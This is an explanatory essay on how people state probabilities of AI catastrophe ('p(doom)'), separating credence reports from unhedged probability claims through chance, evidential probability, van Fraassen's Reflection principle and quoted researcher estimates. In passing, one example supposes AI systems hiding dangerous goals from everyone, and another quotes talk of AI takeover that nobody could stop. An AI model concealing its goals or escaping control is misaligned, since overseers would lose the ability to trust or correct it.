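# Credence reports and unhedged probability claims about AI catastrophe

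## What are the two ways of stating a probability of AI catastrophe?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably bad and permanent loss. Some of them give a probability for this, which they call "p(doom)", and they state it in two ways. A *probability claim*, such as "the probability of doom is 20 percent", is impersonal and sounds like a claim about AI and the future. A *credence report*, such as "my p(doom) is 20 percent", is in the first person and sounds like a remark about how confident the speaker is.

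Suppose Ana and Ben both use "doom" to mean an existential catastrophe that AI causes before 2100. Ana says that the probability of doom is 20 percent, and Ben says that it is 2 percent. They seem to be having an ordinary dispute in which at most one of them is right. Neither can show the other a calculation that would settle it, so Ana backs off and says she only meant that her p(doom) is 20 percent. Ben replies that his is 2 percent. Each can now accept what the other has just said, because both are accurately reporting how confident they are. Yet neither has changed their mind about AI, and if asked whether to halt the training of a very large model, they might well give opposite answers for the same reasons as before. It is hard to say whether their disagreement has ended or they are just no longer expressing it.

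### Where "p(doom)" came from

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members like to reason with explicit probabilities. For years the term was shorthand within that community and partly a joke. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI.

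It reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, which increased public attention further, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

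Probabilities of AI doom are hard to compare because speakers differ on what counts as doom and by when. Axios listed Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which is for human extinction, alongside the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that leave most people alive. A single speaker may also give different figures for different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the now standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave about 20 percent to a takeover by AI. He gave about 50 percent to the broader possibility that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and either figure could be quoted as his p(doom).

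Some of the apparent disagreement between experts therefore comes from differing definitions and would disappear if they defined their terms in a sentence or two. Ana and Ben have already agreed on the outcome and the deadline, so their remaining difference has another source.

### Credence, chance and evidential probability

Part of the trouble is that "probability" has more than one meaning. The philosophy paper *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) uses an example to distinguish three of them. Suppose there are two trick coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both sides. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which trick coin to use, picks up that trick coin, and is about to toss it. You know all this, but you did not see how the fair coin landed. What is the probability that the trick coin will come up heads?

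In one sense the answer is either 0 or 1, because the trick coin is already in the person's hand and has either two heads or none. Philosophers call this objective kind of probability *chance*. It depends on how the world is, not on anyone's evidence or opinion.

In another sense the answer is plainly one half, and most people would give it without hesitating. This is *evidential probability*, which is how strongly a given body of evidence supports a proposition. One can derive the figure from a rule known as the Principal Principle, which links evidential probability to chance. If E stands for evidential probability, the rule is

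E(heads, given that the chance of heads is n) = n.

Your evidence equally supports the trick coin's chance of heads being 1 and its being 0, so your evidential probability of heads is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. This probability depends on your evidence. For a bystander who saw the fair coin land, it is already 0 or 1, even though you are both looking at the same trick coin, with the same chance of landing heads.

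Your *credence* is your own degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone who feels lucky is 0.9 confident that a coin will land heads, then 0.9 is their credence, however poorly the evidence supports it. An ideally rational person's credence would equal the evidential probability, but people are not ideally rational, so inferring one number from the other requires an argument.

Philosophers also disagree about what a credence is. On the traditional view, the degree belongs to the attitude, so a high credence in rain is a strong belief that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci put the degree in what the person believes, so a high credence in rain is a belief that rain has a high evidential probability. If they are right, Ana's two sentences are closer in meaning than they seem, because her credence of 20 percent would itself be a belief about a probability. The definition of credence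 as degree of confidence is compatible with both views.

Doom may resemble the trick coin. Undiscovered facts about how AI systems acquire their goals may already settle whether people will be able to control very capable systems. The chance of doom might then be close to 0 or close to 1 today, even though the evidence anyone has supports a probability in between. Ana could hold that view and still say 20 percent, as long as she was not talking about chance.

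Everyone who hears about the coins can work out the one half, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is less clear. Buchanan and Dogramaci themselves allow that the evidence may fix no precise probability for some propositions, such as that it will rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now. A precise probability seems at least as unlikely for a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened, caused by machines that do not exist yet. The evidence might rule out 0.001 percent and 99 percent but not settle whether Ana's number or Ben's is right. Rival philosophical theories of what a probability claim means differ on whether a claim like Ana's could be true in such a case.

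In everyday English, "chance", "probability" and "likelihood" are interchangeable, so a speaker who mentions "a 25 percent chance" in an interview has usually not chosen the word "chance" to mean objective probability.

### Asserting, hedging, reporting and expressing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines an *assertion* as the act of claiming that something is the case. This act is different from the proposition asserted. Ana asserts that the probability of doom is 20 percent when she tells Ben so, but not when she asks whether it is 20 percent, or when she says "if the probability of doom is 20 percent, the laboratories should stop". Ben could accept that conditional and still put the probability at 2 percent. By this definition, a credence report is also an assertion. When Ana says "my p(doom) is 20 percent", she claims that she has a certain degree of confidence,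 so on the face of it her claim is about herself rather than doom.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase, such as "I think" or "probably", that weakens what a speaker is committed to. Ana made an unhedged claim about the probability when she said "the probability that AI will destroy us is 20 percent", and Ben's contradiction was also unhedged. She could have hedged by saying "I think the probability is 20 percent". The number itself can look like a hedge because her claim is more cautious than "AI will destroy us" and could be true even if AI never destroys us.

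*Reporting* a state of mind also differs from *expressing* it. Speakers report a belief by saying that they have it, and express it by showing it while talking about something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says "there are black swans" is talking about swans and does not also claim to have a belief about them, but listeners will still gather that the speaker believes in black swans. A puzzle made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore shows how tight this connection is. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could be true, yet it is very odd to assert, because the speaker takes back in the second half what the first half conveyed.

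The two kinds of statement are also false under different conditions. "There are black swans" is true if such birds exist, whatever the speaker believes, but "I believe that there are black swans" is false if the speaker has no such belief, even if the birds exist. If this carries over to probabilities, Ana expressed her credence when she said "the probability of doom is 20 percent" and reported it when she said "my p(doom) is 20 percent". Ben could learn how confident she is from either sentence.

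Wording alone does not always show whether a speaker is reporting a credence or making an unhedged probability claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if somebody asks me what I believe and I answer "there are black swans", I have in effect told them about my belief, and I have misled them if I do not hold it. Similarly, people in AI often ask each other "what's your p(doom)?" The reply "20 percent" is most naturally a credence report, even without the word "my", because the question asked for one.

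### What people actually say

Some statements use only one of the two forms. Amodei's "there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" is a probability claim, with no first person. The podcast host Lex Fridman gave a credence report when he said "my p(doom) is about 10%" in a 2025 interview with Google's chief executive. But two of the statements that drew the most attention in the autumn of 2026 mix the two forms.

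Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November with what he called his most important sentence. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, quotes him as saying of the coming three years, "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover". Without "I think", this would still be a probability claim, though one without a number. Those words hedge the claim, but it is unclear how much they weaken it. In the longer passage that Wells (2026) transcribed in *Driverless*, Christiano says a moment later, of a world in which AI systems are in control and nobody can stop them, "I think this is a terrible situation", which he can hardly have doubted. Some speakers say "I think" to mark an opinion as theirs, and some say it out of habit, and a listener in the hall could not have told from the grammar alone why Christiano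 said it.

Wells reports Christiano as saying that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Christiano also put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), introducing an interview in *Paul Christiano*, writes that "Paul thinks" there is a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowdown, that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. These figures do not conflict, because the first covers three years, the second covers one, and the third is for an AI that could seize power, whether or not it does. Patel's phrasing also mixes the two ways of stating a probability, this time in the third person, since "Paul thinks" is about Christiano and "there is a 1 in 3 chance" is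 about AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote his much-quoted sentence in September in a post supporting Coxon. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reproduces the post. Hubinger first wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", which reports a belief he shares with colleagues. He then wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Here "it" is a probability, so "I personally think" again introduces an impersonal claim. Coming after "we", the word "personally" makes clear that the figure is his own and not his colleagues' or his employer's, and it may not be meant to weaken the claim. Axios kept the qualification as "in his view". The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could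 kill all humans"*, omitted it, as press reports often do with such phrases.

The software engineer Jake Gold thinks the qualification makes little difference. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), a reply to Hubinger, he argues that anyone who states a probability implies that they have expertise and evidence. He writes that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold acknowledges that such figures are credences, based mostly on judgment, and that credences are useful for comparing and revising beliefs. But he still calls it irresponsible to say in public that one *believes* the figure is above 10 percent.

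Hubinger needed no data on extinctions if he was only telling people what he himself thinks, but a sentence with both "I personally think" and "it is >10%" in it doesn't make clear that he was. Ana's retreat to "my p(doom) is 20 percent" is more clearly a report of her own credence, but it runs into the same difficulty. If the sentence is only about Ana, she needs only self-knowledge to say it, and Ben can object only that she has misjudged her own mind. But Ben will probably want to ask her why 20, and to tell her that it is too high. If he may do that, her report has to be judged by something besides her psychology, and it becomes less obvious what she gained by changing the wording. Otherwise, two people who would make opposite decisions about AI have nothing left to argue about.

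## What does a speaker do by saying "my p(doom) is 20 percent"?

The simplest answer is that Ana is describing herself, as she would by telling a doctor that her temperature is 38 degrees. Philosophers call this view *descriptivism*. If it is right, her credence report is true if her confidence is about 0.2 and false otherwise, whatever the facts about AI.

### Promises and intentions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen attacked descriptivism in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Suppose someone promises you a horse and never delivers it. When you complain, they reply that "I promise you a horse" was a statement about themselves that turned out to be false. The excuse is ridiculous because making a promise put them under an obligation, and they can't escape it by calling the promise a description of themselves. Van Fraassen thinks that people who state how confident they are also take on a commitment,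 a view he calls *voluntarism*. On this view, Ana has to stand behind her 20 percent.

Promising is an imperfect model, because saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise, whereas Ana doesn't acquire a credence of 20 percent by saying she has one. Van Fraassen also compares stating an opinion with stating an intention, which fits better because people generally have an intention before they mention it and can misdescribe it. But someone who says "I intend to pay you back on Friday" has done more than describe their mind. If you ask how likely they are to pay and they answer "not at all likely, I was only telling you about my intentions", you will doubt that they ever intended to. They may change their plans later for a good reason, but while they have the plan they can't treat it as merely a fact about themselves.

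Ana would sound similarly odd if she said "my p(doom) is 20 percent, which is far too high". A nervous passenger can say "I'm terrified, though flying is perfectly safe", because people can feel a fear they consider unfounded. It is much harder to make sense of someone who states their degree of confidence and also calls it mistaken.

### Reflection and the Table Hands race

Van Fraassen's main argument for voluntarism relies on a principle he calls *Reflection*, about how your present opinions should relate to opinions you may hold later. For any proposition A and any number r, it requires that

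P(A, given that your later credence in A will be r) = r,

where P is your present credence. Supposing that you will be 70 percent confident of rain tomorrow morning, for example, you should be 70 percent confident of it now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, explains the principle as telling people to treat their future selves as experts. Roughly, your present credence should equal the credence you expect to have later, averaged over the possibilities.

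Ana can satisfy this while expecting to change her mind. She might think next year's research has a 25 percent chance of raising her p(doom) to 50 percent and a 75 percent chance of lowering it to 10 percent. The average is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20 percent, her current p(doom). Reflection also allows large changes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk. He would have violated Reflection only if he had expected the rise and kept his credence at 20 percent anyway.

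Van Fraassen illustrates a violation of Reflection with a racehorse called Table Hands. You think there is a 0.4 probability that by tomorrow morning your credence in Table Hands winning will be 1/3, and a 0.3 probability that you will have that credence and the horse will lose. That leaves a probability of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 that you will have that credence and the horse will win. Your credence now that Table Hands will win, given that your credence tomorrow will be 1/3, is therefore 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3.

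A bookmaker who knows no more than you do can make money from this gap. With stakes chosen to give round numbers, the bookmaker sells you three bets today, each at a price you consider fair:

- For $36, a bet that pays $120 if your credence tomorrow is 1/3 and the horse loses.
- For $54, a bet that pays $90 if your credence tomorrow is anything else.
- For $4, a bet that pays $10 if your credence tomorrow is 1/3.

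You have spent $94. If your credence tomorrow is not 1/3, you collect $90 and lose $4. If it is 1/3, you collect $10, and the bookmaker offers to buy back the $120 bet. You now think the horse has a 2/3 probability of losing, so you accept $80 for the bet. This brings your total to $90, and you have again lost $4. Philosophers use the term *Dutch book* for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

Reflection still looks far too demanding if a credence is only a psychological fact. You know that you make mistakes, and tomorrow you might be tired or drunk, so it's unclear why you should assume that your future confidence will be exactly right. It seems commendably modest to think that horses like Table Hands win only a quarter of the time when you give them a one-in-three chance. Van Fraassen concludes that only voluntarism makes sense of Reflection. In his view, people who express opinions can't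 disown the opinions they will come to hold, just as people who make a promise can't add that their promises are usually worthless.

Critics replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would derange him. If Ana knows that a drug will make her certain of doom tomorrow, she shouldn't be certain of it today. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them with a more general version of his theory, which no longer relied on Dutch books.

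Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock gave a different reply in *Reflections on Reflection* (1994). They argue that people can satisfy Reflection without thinking themselves infallible, as long as they don't expect to err more in one direction than in the other. The bettor in the Table Hands example already expects tomorrow's figure of 1/3 to be too high by a specific amount. A descriptivist can explain what is wrong with that without appealing to promises. If you know that you overestimate a horse's chances, you should correct for it before you arrive at 1/3, just as you would subtract two kilos from the reading on a bathroom scale that you know reads two kilos heavy.

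Green and Hitchcock seem to be right that Reflection gives voluntarism no special support. Descriptivists can also account more easily for Ulysses, who foresees a bias that he won't be able to correct when the time comes and so has good reason not to defer to his later self. Beardman's *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* is closer to van Fraassen's view. It takes the principle to be about what people do when they avow a belief, not how far they should trust their future judgment. But this presupposes that avowing a belief is different from stating a fact about oneself, which descriptivists deny.

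Voluntarism therefore has to rest on the comparison with intentions. That comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that Ana is describing herself. "I intend to pay you back on Friday" is false if the speaker has no such intention, and it also commits the speaker. Ana can likewise describe herself and commit herself with the same report, so descriptivism is wrong only if it adds that she is *merely* describing herself. How much she has committed herself to depends on the norms of assertion.

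### "I think" as a hedge

Many sentences that begin with "I think" are mainly about what follows those words, not about the speaker. The philosopher J. O. Urmson discussed such sentences in a 1952 article, *Parenthetical Verbs*, which the blog post *Grice and Urmson* (2012) paraphrases closely. The verbs he groups together include "know", "believe" and "suppose". Someone can say "I suppose the house is very old" or move the verb and say "the house is, I suppose, very old". Urmson contrasts these verbs with ones like "read". People say "I am reading" to report what they are doing at the moment, but nobody says "I am believing that the house is old". In his view, a speaker who adds "I suppose" is talking about the house and indicating how far the listener should rely on the remark.

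The linguist Mandy Simons similarly argues in *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition* that the clause after a verb like "think" can carry the main point, while the speaker often uses the verb to indicate the claim's source or reliability. If you ask whether the bank is open on Saturdays and I say "I think it is", I have answered a question about the bank.

"I think the probability of doom is 20 percent" is usually a hedged claim of this kind. So is "my estimate is 20 percent", despite the word "my", because an estimate can be wrong even when the speaker reports it accurately. A police officer who says "my estimate is five thousand" about a crowd of nine thousand has made a mistake. "My p(doom)" is harder to classify because it can mean either "my credence in doom", which is a fact about the speaker, or "my estimate of the probability of doom", which the speaker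 could get wrong as the officer did.

The question a speaker was asked usually helps to show whether she is making a claim about AI or reporting her own belief, as it does with replies to "what's your p(doom)?". When Ana says "I think there's a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe", she is talking about AI if Ben has asked how dangerous AI is, and about herself if a psychologist studying anxiety among AI researchers has asked what she believes. It also helps to consider what would contradict her. "No, it's more like 2 percent" contradicts a hedged claim about doom, while something like "come on, you don't really believe that" contradicts a self-report.

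Two quotations collected in If Anyone Builds It show the difference between reporting one's confidence and making a claim about AI. Hendrycks said of his p(doom) that "it has been lower in the past". He was describing a change in his own confidence, not claiming that the world had become four times as dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said "I think AI doom is 70% likely" and added that people who put it below about 20 percent were very unreasonable. People can't be unreasonable merely because their state of mind differs from his, so he must have meant his 70 percent as a claim about what to expect from AI.

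"I think" can weaken a claim a little or a lot. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, discusses a football pundit who, when asked who will win the Champions League, says "I think Tranmere will win." The pundit may mean only that Tranmere is the likeliest winner. With 36 teams in the competition, that could be true at a credence just above 1 in 36, which is less than 3 percent. Some philosophers infer that belief itself requires very little confidence. Weatherson resists this inference and reserves "belief" for what a person is willing to start from when deliberating, whatever the word "think" may cover. Someone who says "I think the probability of doom is 20 percent" may similarly mean that 20 percent is their best guess among many candidates, none of which they would rely on.

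A hedged claim still expresses a credence. If Ana tells Ben "I think it's 20 percent" but privately puts the probability of doom at 60 percent, she has misled him about her own credence as well as about AI.

### How people know their own credences

Even a plain self-report can be mistaken if people do not know how confident they are. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, asks how anyone knows this. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey rejected the idea that people detect a feeling of conviction and judge its strength, because the beliefs they hold most firmly often come with no feeling at all. For example, people are confident that the floor will hold without feeling strongly about it.

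Dogramaci prefers an account that begins with an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If somebody asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider things such as armies and alliances, just as you would if they had asked whether there *will* be a war. You don't inspect your mind. Dogramaci extends this to degrees of confidence. You think about the world, conclude something like "there probably will be a war", and infer that you have a high credence in one. You may also notice what you silently say to yourself, which gives you some evidence of your opinion that nobody else has.

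If this is how Ana knows her p(doom), she learned it by thinking about AI rather than by introspection. That explains why Ben finds it natural to ask "why 20?", even if her credence report was strictly about herself.

The method also has limited precision. Dogramaci writes that, outside a casino, nobody can honestly report exact numbers that they think are their actual degrees of belief. People can still be more specific than "high" or "low" by making comparisons. They can judge that one thing is twice as likely as another, or as likely as a die landing on an even number. Ana might think doom is a little more likely than rolling a six (about 17 percent) and a little less likely than getting heads twice in a row (25 percent). "20 percent" then describes her belief fairly, just as "a twenty-minute walk" fairly describes one that takes eighteen. Saying "20.3 percent" would imply more precision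 than her belief has. This imprecision is too small to explain why Ben's figure is ten times lower than hers.

Some prominent AI researchers have acknowledged how rough their own figures are. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind prefaced her 20 percent with "off the top of my head" when asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. When an interviewer guessed more than 10 and less than 90 percent, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, said he would probably give the same range. Hinton once declined to give an estimate. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* records him putting the probability "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent" and laughing. Leike's range may be the most accurate credence report he could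 have given. If a person's confidence is vague, no single number describes it exactly, and a range can be more accurate even if it sounds less informative.

A precise-sounding figure may also stand for something other than a credence. The forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?* is by someone who usually reports a p(doom) of 50 percent, although every future they can imagine in detail, if AI development continues, ends badly. The 50 percent is an allowance for considerations they haven't thought of, and they worry that people will take it to mean that things work out half the time. The report is true if this person is 50 percent confident of doom after making the allowance, but false if they are really close to certain and cite the figure only as a measure of how much they don't know.

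### Bets and wheels

Economists and philosophers have traditionally measured credences by looking at bets. If Ana will pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain horse wins, her credence that it will win is about 0.2. This method has general problems. Ana may dislike gambling, for instance, or care less about the second hundred dollars than about the first. Dogramaci points out that even if we knew someone's preferences and values perfectly, we could work out only which of their credences are higher than others, unless we also assumed that their credences obeyed the laws of probability.

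Bets on doom have a worse problem. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless at any probability, because nobody will be around to collect. A ticket that pays $100 if there is no doom is worth about as much to Ana as a guaranteed $100 at the same date, since she has no use for money if there is doom. So Ana and Ben should offer the same prices even if their probabilities of doom differ. Scoring forecasts has a similar problem.

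One possible fix is to pay the pessimist in advance. Ben gives Ana $100 today, and she or her heirs repay a larger sum in 2100 if the world survives. But over 74 years, a 20 percent chance of never having to repay raises the annual interest rate Ana would accept by only about 0.3 percentage points, because 1.003^74 is roughly 1/0.8. Her opinions about inflation, or about whether her heirs would pay, could easily affect the terms she accepts more than her p(doom) does.

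A thought experiment with a wheel avoids the trouble with money. A genie offers to decide the fate of the world by spinning a wheel. A known share of the wheel, p, is marked "doom", and if the wheel stops anywhere else, there will be no doom. You can accept the offer or leave the world on its present course. You should accept if p is 0 and refuse if p is 1. Your p(doom) is the value of p at which you would switch from accepting to refusing.

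Let p be the wheel's chance of doom, q your credence in doom on the present course, G the value you put on a future without doom, and D the value you put on a future with it. Spinning is worth pD + (1 − p)G to you, and not spinning is worth qD + (1 − q)G. The difference is (q − p)(G − D). Since G is greater than D, you should spin whenever p is less than q, however much worse doom would be. A bet is a poorer measure of your credence because the size and usefulness of its payoff also affect whether you take it. If the genie offered Ana and Ben a wheel with a 10 percent chance of doom, Ana would spin it to halve the risk, and Ben would be horrified, because in his view she would be multiplying it by five.

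The wheel also gets around Dogramaci's point that preferences establish only an ordering. Ana knows the wheel's chances, so her credence that a one-fifth slice will come up is presumably one fifth. Once she ranks doom between two slices of known size, the ordering puts numerical bounds on her credence in doom.

But the test works only if the wheel's doom comes at the same time as the doom it replaces, since anyone would prefer a catastrophe in 2090 to the same one today. The good outcomes also have to be equally good. If Ana expects that many futures without doom would still be grim, and the genie promises a pleasant one, she might accept a wheel with more than a 20 percent chance of doom. Some people also prefer known chances to unknown ones, and some would refuse to spin at any odds because they don't want to be responsible for the result. And since nobody will face the genie, Ana can only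 imagine her choice, and to do that she has to think about AI again. The wheel is mostly useful for making the question definite. The forum user who reports 50 percent could use it to check that figure by asking whether they would accept a wheel with a 70 percent chance of doom.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences

Suppose Ana hears that a group of well-informed people whose judgment she respects put doom at 5 percent. Going by the arguments alone, she would still say 20 percent, but she suspects they have noticed something she missed, so she lowers her credence to 10 percent. Her *independent impression* is 20 percent, and her *all-things-considered credence* is 10 percent. An independent impression can take account of other people's arguments, and leaves out only the fact that they hold the opinions they do.

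The distinction comes from blogs. In April 2008 Rolf Nelson complained in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias that there was no accepted term for the opinion people hold before factoring in the opinions of others. Finney (2008) asked readers for one in *Naming beliefs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression*. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended on LessWrong that people keep such impressions explicitly separate from their beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the line was sharp, asking whether something you looked up in an encyclopedia is your own impression or somebody else's. In 2017 Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

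Listeners can go wrong if they don't know whether a speaker is reporting an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence. *EA Concepts*, a short guide on the same forum, gives an example with two friends who each average their own figure with whatever the other tells them. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60 percent chance of rain, and Max's is 80 percent. Aaron speaks first, and Max moves to 70 percent. Aaron then asks for Max's view, hears "70 percent", and moves to 65 percent. If Max had reported his original impression, Aaron would have reached 70 percent too. Instead Aaron counted his own opinion twice, because Max's answer already included it. For this reason, people on these forums often advise giving independent impressions in discussion and acting on all-things-considered credences.

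Hinton gave two figures for the existential threat from AI in a single answer in 2024. He said he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent", which is the part If Anyone Builds It quotes. He added that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 percent was plausible once he took into account "the opinions of everybody I know". The 10 to 20 percent that newspapers usually attribute to him is therefore the figure he reached by deferring to others.

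It is less clear which figure is Hinton's p(doom). If he has deferred to his colleagues, his credence is 10 to 20 percent, and "more than 50 percent" is what it would be based on the arguments alone. But he said "I actually think", which suggests that he may still be more than 50 percent confident and gives the lower figure in public out of respect for those who disagree. In that case "my p(doom) is 10 to 20 percent" would be false as a report of his credence, though it might be a good summary of expert opinion. The genie could test which figure is his credence by offering him a wheel with a 30 percent chance of doom.

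## What could make "the probability of doom is 20 percent" true?

A credence report is true if the speaker has the credence. It is much harder to say what would make the impersonal sentence true. Ana might be claiming that doom has a certain chance, or that some body of evidence supports it to a certain degree. She might also be reporting her own confidence, even though the sentence doesn't mention her. Some philosophers hold that the sentence only expresses her credence and doesn't state an ordinary fact.

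These answers differ on whether Ana could accept "my p(doom) is 20 percent" while rejecting "the probability of doom is 20 percent". If she could, the change of wording matters a great deal.

### Chance

If Ana is talking about chance, her claim is true only if the present state of the world gives doom a one-in-five chance, regardless of what anybody knows about it. There may be no such chance. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) discusses Amy, who is 50 percent confident that her package has arrived. Amy knows that the chance is already 0 or 1, because the delivery either happened or didn't, so her opinion can't be that the chance is 50 percent. Her opinion isn't about a frequency either, since nobody has delivered this package many times over. Doom is in the future, so an intermediate chance is more plausible than in Amy's case. But nobody has a record of similar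 planets to calculate a frequency from, and the chance may already be close to 0 or 1.

Suppose doom does have an intermediate chance. Ana thinks the chance depends on whether today's methods of training AI systems would still work on much more capable ones. The answer is already settled, though nobody knows it. She thinks the chance of doom is 5 percent if the methods would work and 35 percent if they wouldn't. She gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so her credence in doom is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 = 20 percent. But she is certain that the chance is either 5 or 35 percent, not 20. So if "probability" means chance, she should accept "my credence in doom is 20 percent" and reject "the probability of doom is 20 percent."

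Van Fraassen gives a similar case with a coin whose chance of landing heads is either 1/2 or 2/3. You consider these equally likely, so your credence in heads is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12. You can say "my credence in heads is 7/12, but the chance of heads is not 7/12" and fully believe it. The sentence "my credence in heads is 7/12, but the chance of heads is 2/3" may also be true, since the coin may be the biased one, but you can't rationally be certain of it. If you became certain that the chance was 2/3, the Principal Principle would require you to raise your credence to 2/3, which would make the first half of the sentence false. Moore's sentence about the rain is odd for a similar reason.

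Ana is in the same position. She can tell Ben that her p(doom) is 20 percent and that the chance of doom is either 5 or 35 percent. She can't add that the chance is 35 percent, even though it may be.

People sometimes use "probability" to mean chance. "The probability of doom is either 5 or 35 percent, depending on whether the training methods hold up" is a good sentence, and Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" sounds like a remark about something in the world that he hadn't been able to determine. But if Ben simply asks Ana for the probability of doom, she will say 20 percent, not "I don't know, but certainly not 20". If she meant chance, she would be asserting something she was sure was false, as would anyone else who reached a figure by averaging over scenarios. The 5-or-35 case therefore counts against chance as the usual meaning of an unhedged figure, though speakers can switch to that meaning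 once they have described the possibilities.

### The speaker's own credence

A probability claim might instead report the speaker's credence, in which case Ana's claim is true if her credence in doom is 20 percent. She would then be right as long as she was sincere and knew her own credence, and her retreat to "my p(doom)" would change only the grammar.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued against a similar view about conditionals, in a passage that Sarah Moss quotes in her 2018 book on probabilistic belief. He argued that speakers who tell you how probable something is want to convince you of that probability, not of the fact that they hold it. Suppose Ana spends an hour taking Ben through her reasons for 20 percent, and he then says, "All right, I'm convinced that you are 20 percent confident." Ben has conceded nothing that she was arguing for, and he could have granted that she was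 20 percent confident before hearing her reasons.

Treating the claim as a disguised report of the speaker's confidence also gives the wrong results in longer sentences. Buchanan and Dogramaci consider the sentence "If I'm a BIV, then it's likely the world is a sad place", where a BIV is a brain in a vat being fed false experiences by a machine. This could well be true, but "If I'm a brain in a vat, I'm confident that the world is a sad place" is probably false, because a brain in a vat wouldn't know that it was one. Similarly, Ana may accept that if AI systems are already hiding dangerous goals from everybody, doom is likely. But she wouldn't accept that if they are, she is confident of doom, because they would have fooled her too. And if the probability of doom were just her degree of confidence, she could lower it by becoming more optimistic.

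Lennertz repeats two older objections to treating credences as beliefs about one's own credences. Patrick Maher noted that such beliefs would have the wrong subject matter, since Amy is wondering about a package, not about herself. David Christensen noted that the account would be circular, because it explains a credence of 50 percent as a belief that one has a credence of 50 percent.

All of this counts against the view that Ana's probability claim is a disguised report of her credence. The claim still expresses her credence, but her having that credence wouldn't make the claim true.

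### Whose evidence?

Evidential probability does better, as it did for the trick coin. If Ana's evidence is evenly balanced between a 5 percent and a 35 percent chance of doom, it supports doom to degree 0.2, so she can accept both of her sentences. But she still has to say whose evidence counts.

Suppose Ana says the probability of doom is 20 percent. If the truth of her claim depends only on her own evidence, Ben, who has read different things, could say 2 percent without contradicting her. If it depends on all the evidence that anybody has, Ana can't justify giving a figure, because she doesn't know what AI companies have found in tests they haven't published.

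Buchanan and Dogramaci reject both options. In their theory, which adapts work by the philosopher John MacFarlane, the truth of the claim depends on the evidence of whoever is assessing it. They distinguish what a belief is *about* from what it merely *concerns*, meaning anything that helps determine whether it is true. Two children in different time zones can both believe that it is noon without having heard of time zones, even though whether each child is right depends on the time zone. Similarly, the truth of Ana's belief that the probability of doom is 20 percent depends on evidence, but her belief isn't *about* anyone's evidence, including her own.

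More formally, they evaluate a probability claim at a pair ⟨w, i⟩, where w is a world and i is a total body of evidence. The world supplies a starting probability for doom, which measures how plausible doom is before any evidence. Ana's claim is true at the pair if updating this probability on i gives 20 percent. Under the theory, anyone who assesses such a claim should use all the evidence they have at the time, and no particular body of evidence is the correct one. So if Ana's evidence supports doom to degree 0.2 and Ben's supports it to degree 0.02, each should count the other's claim as false. If Ana learns something next year that lowers her figure to 10 percent, she should say that her old claim was false, even if it was rational when she made it.

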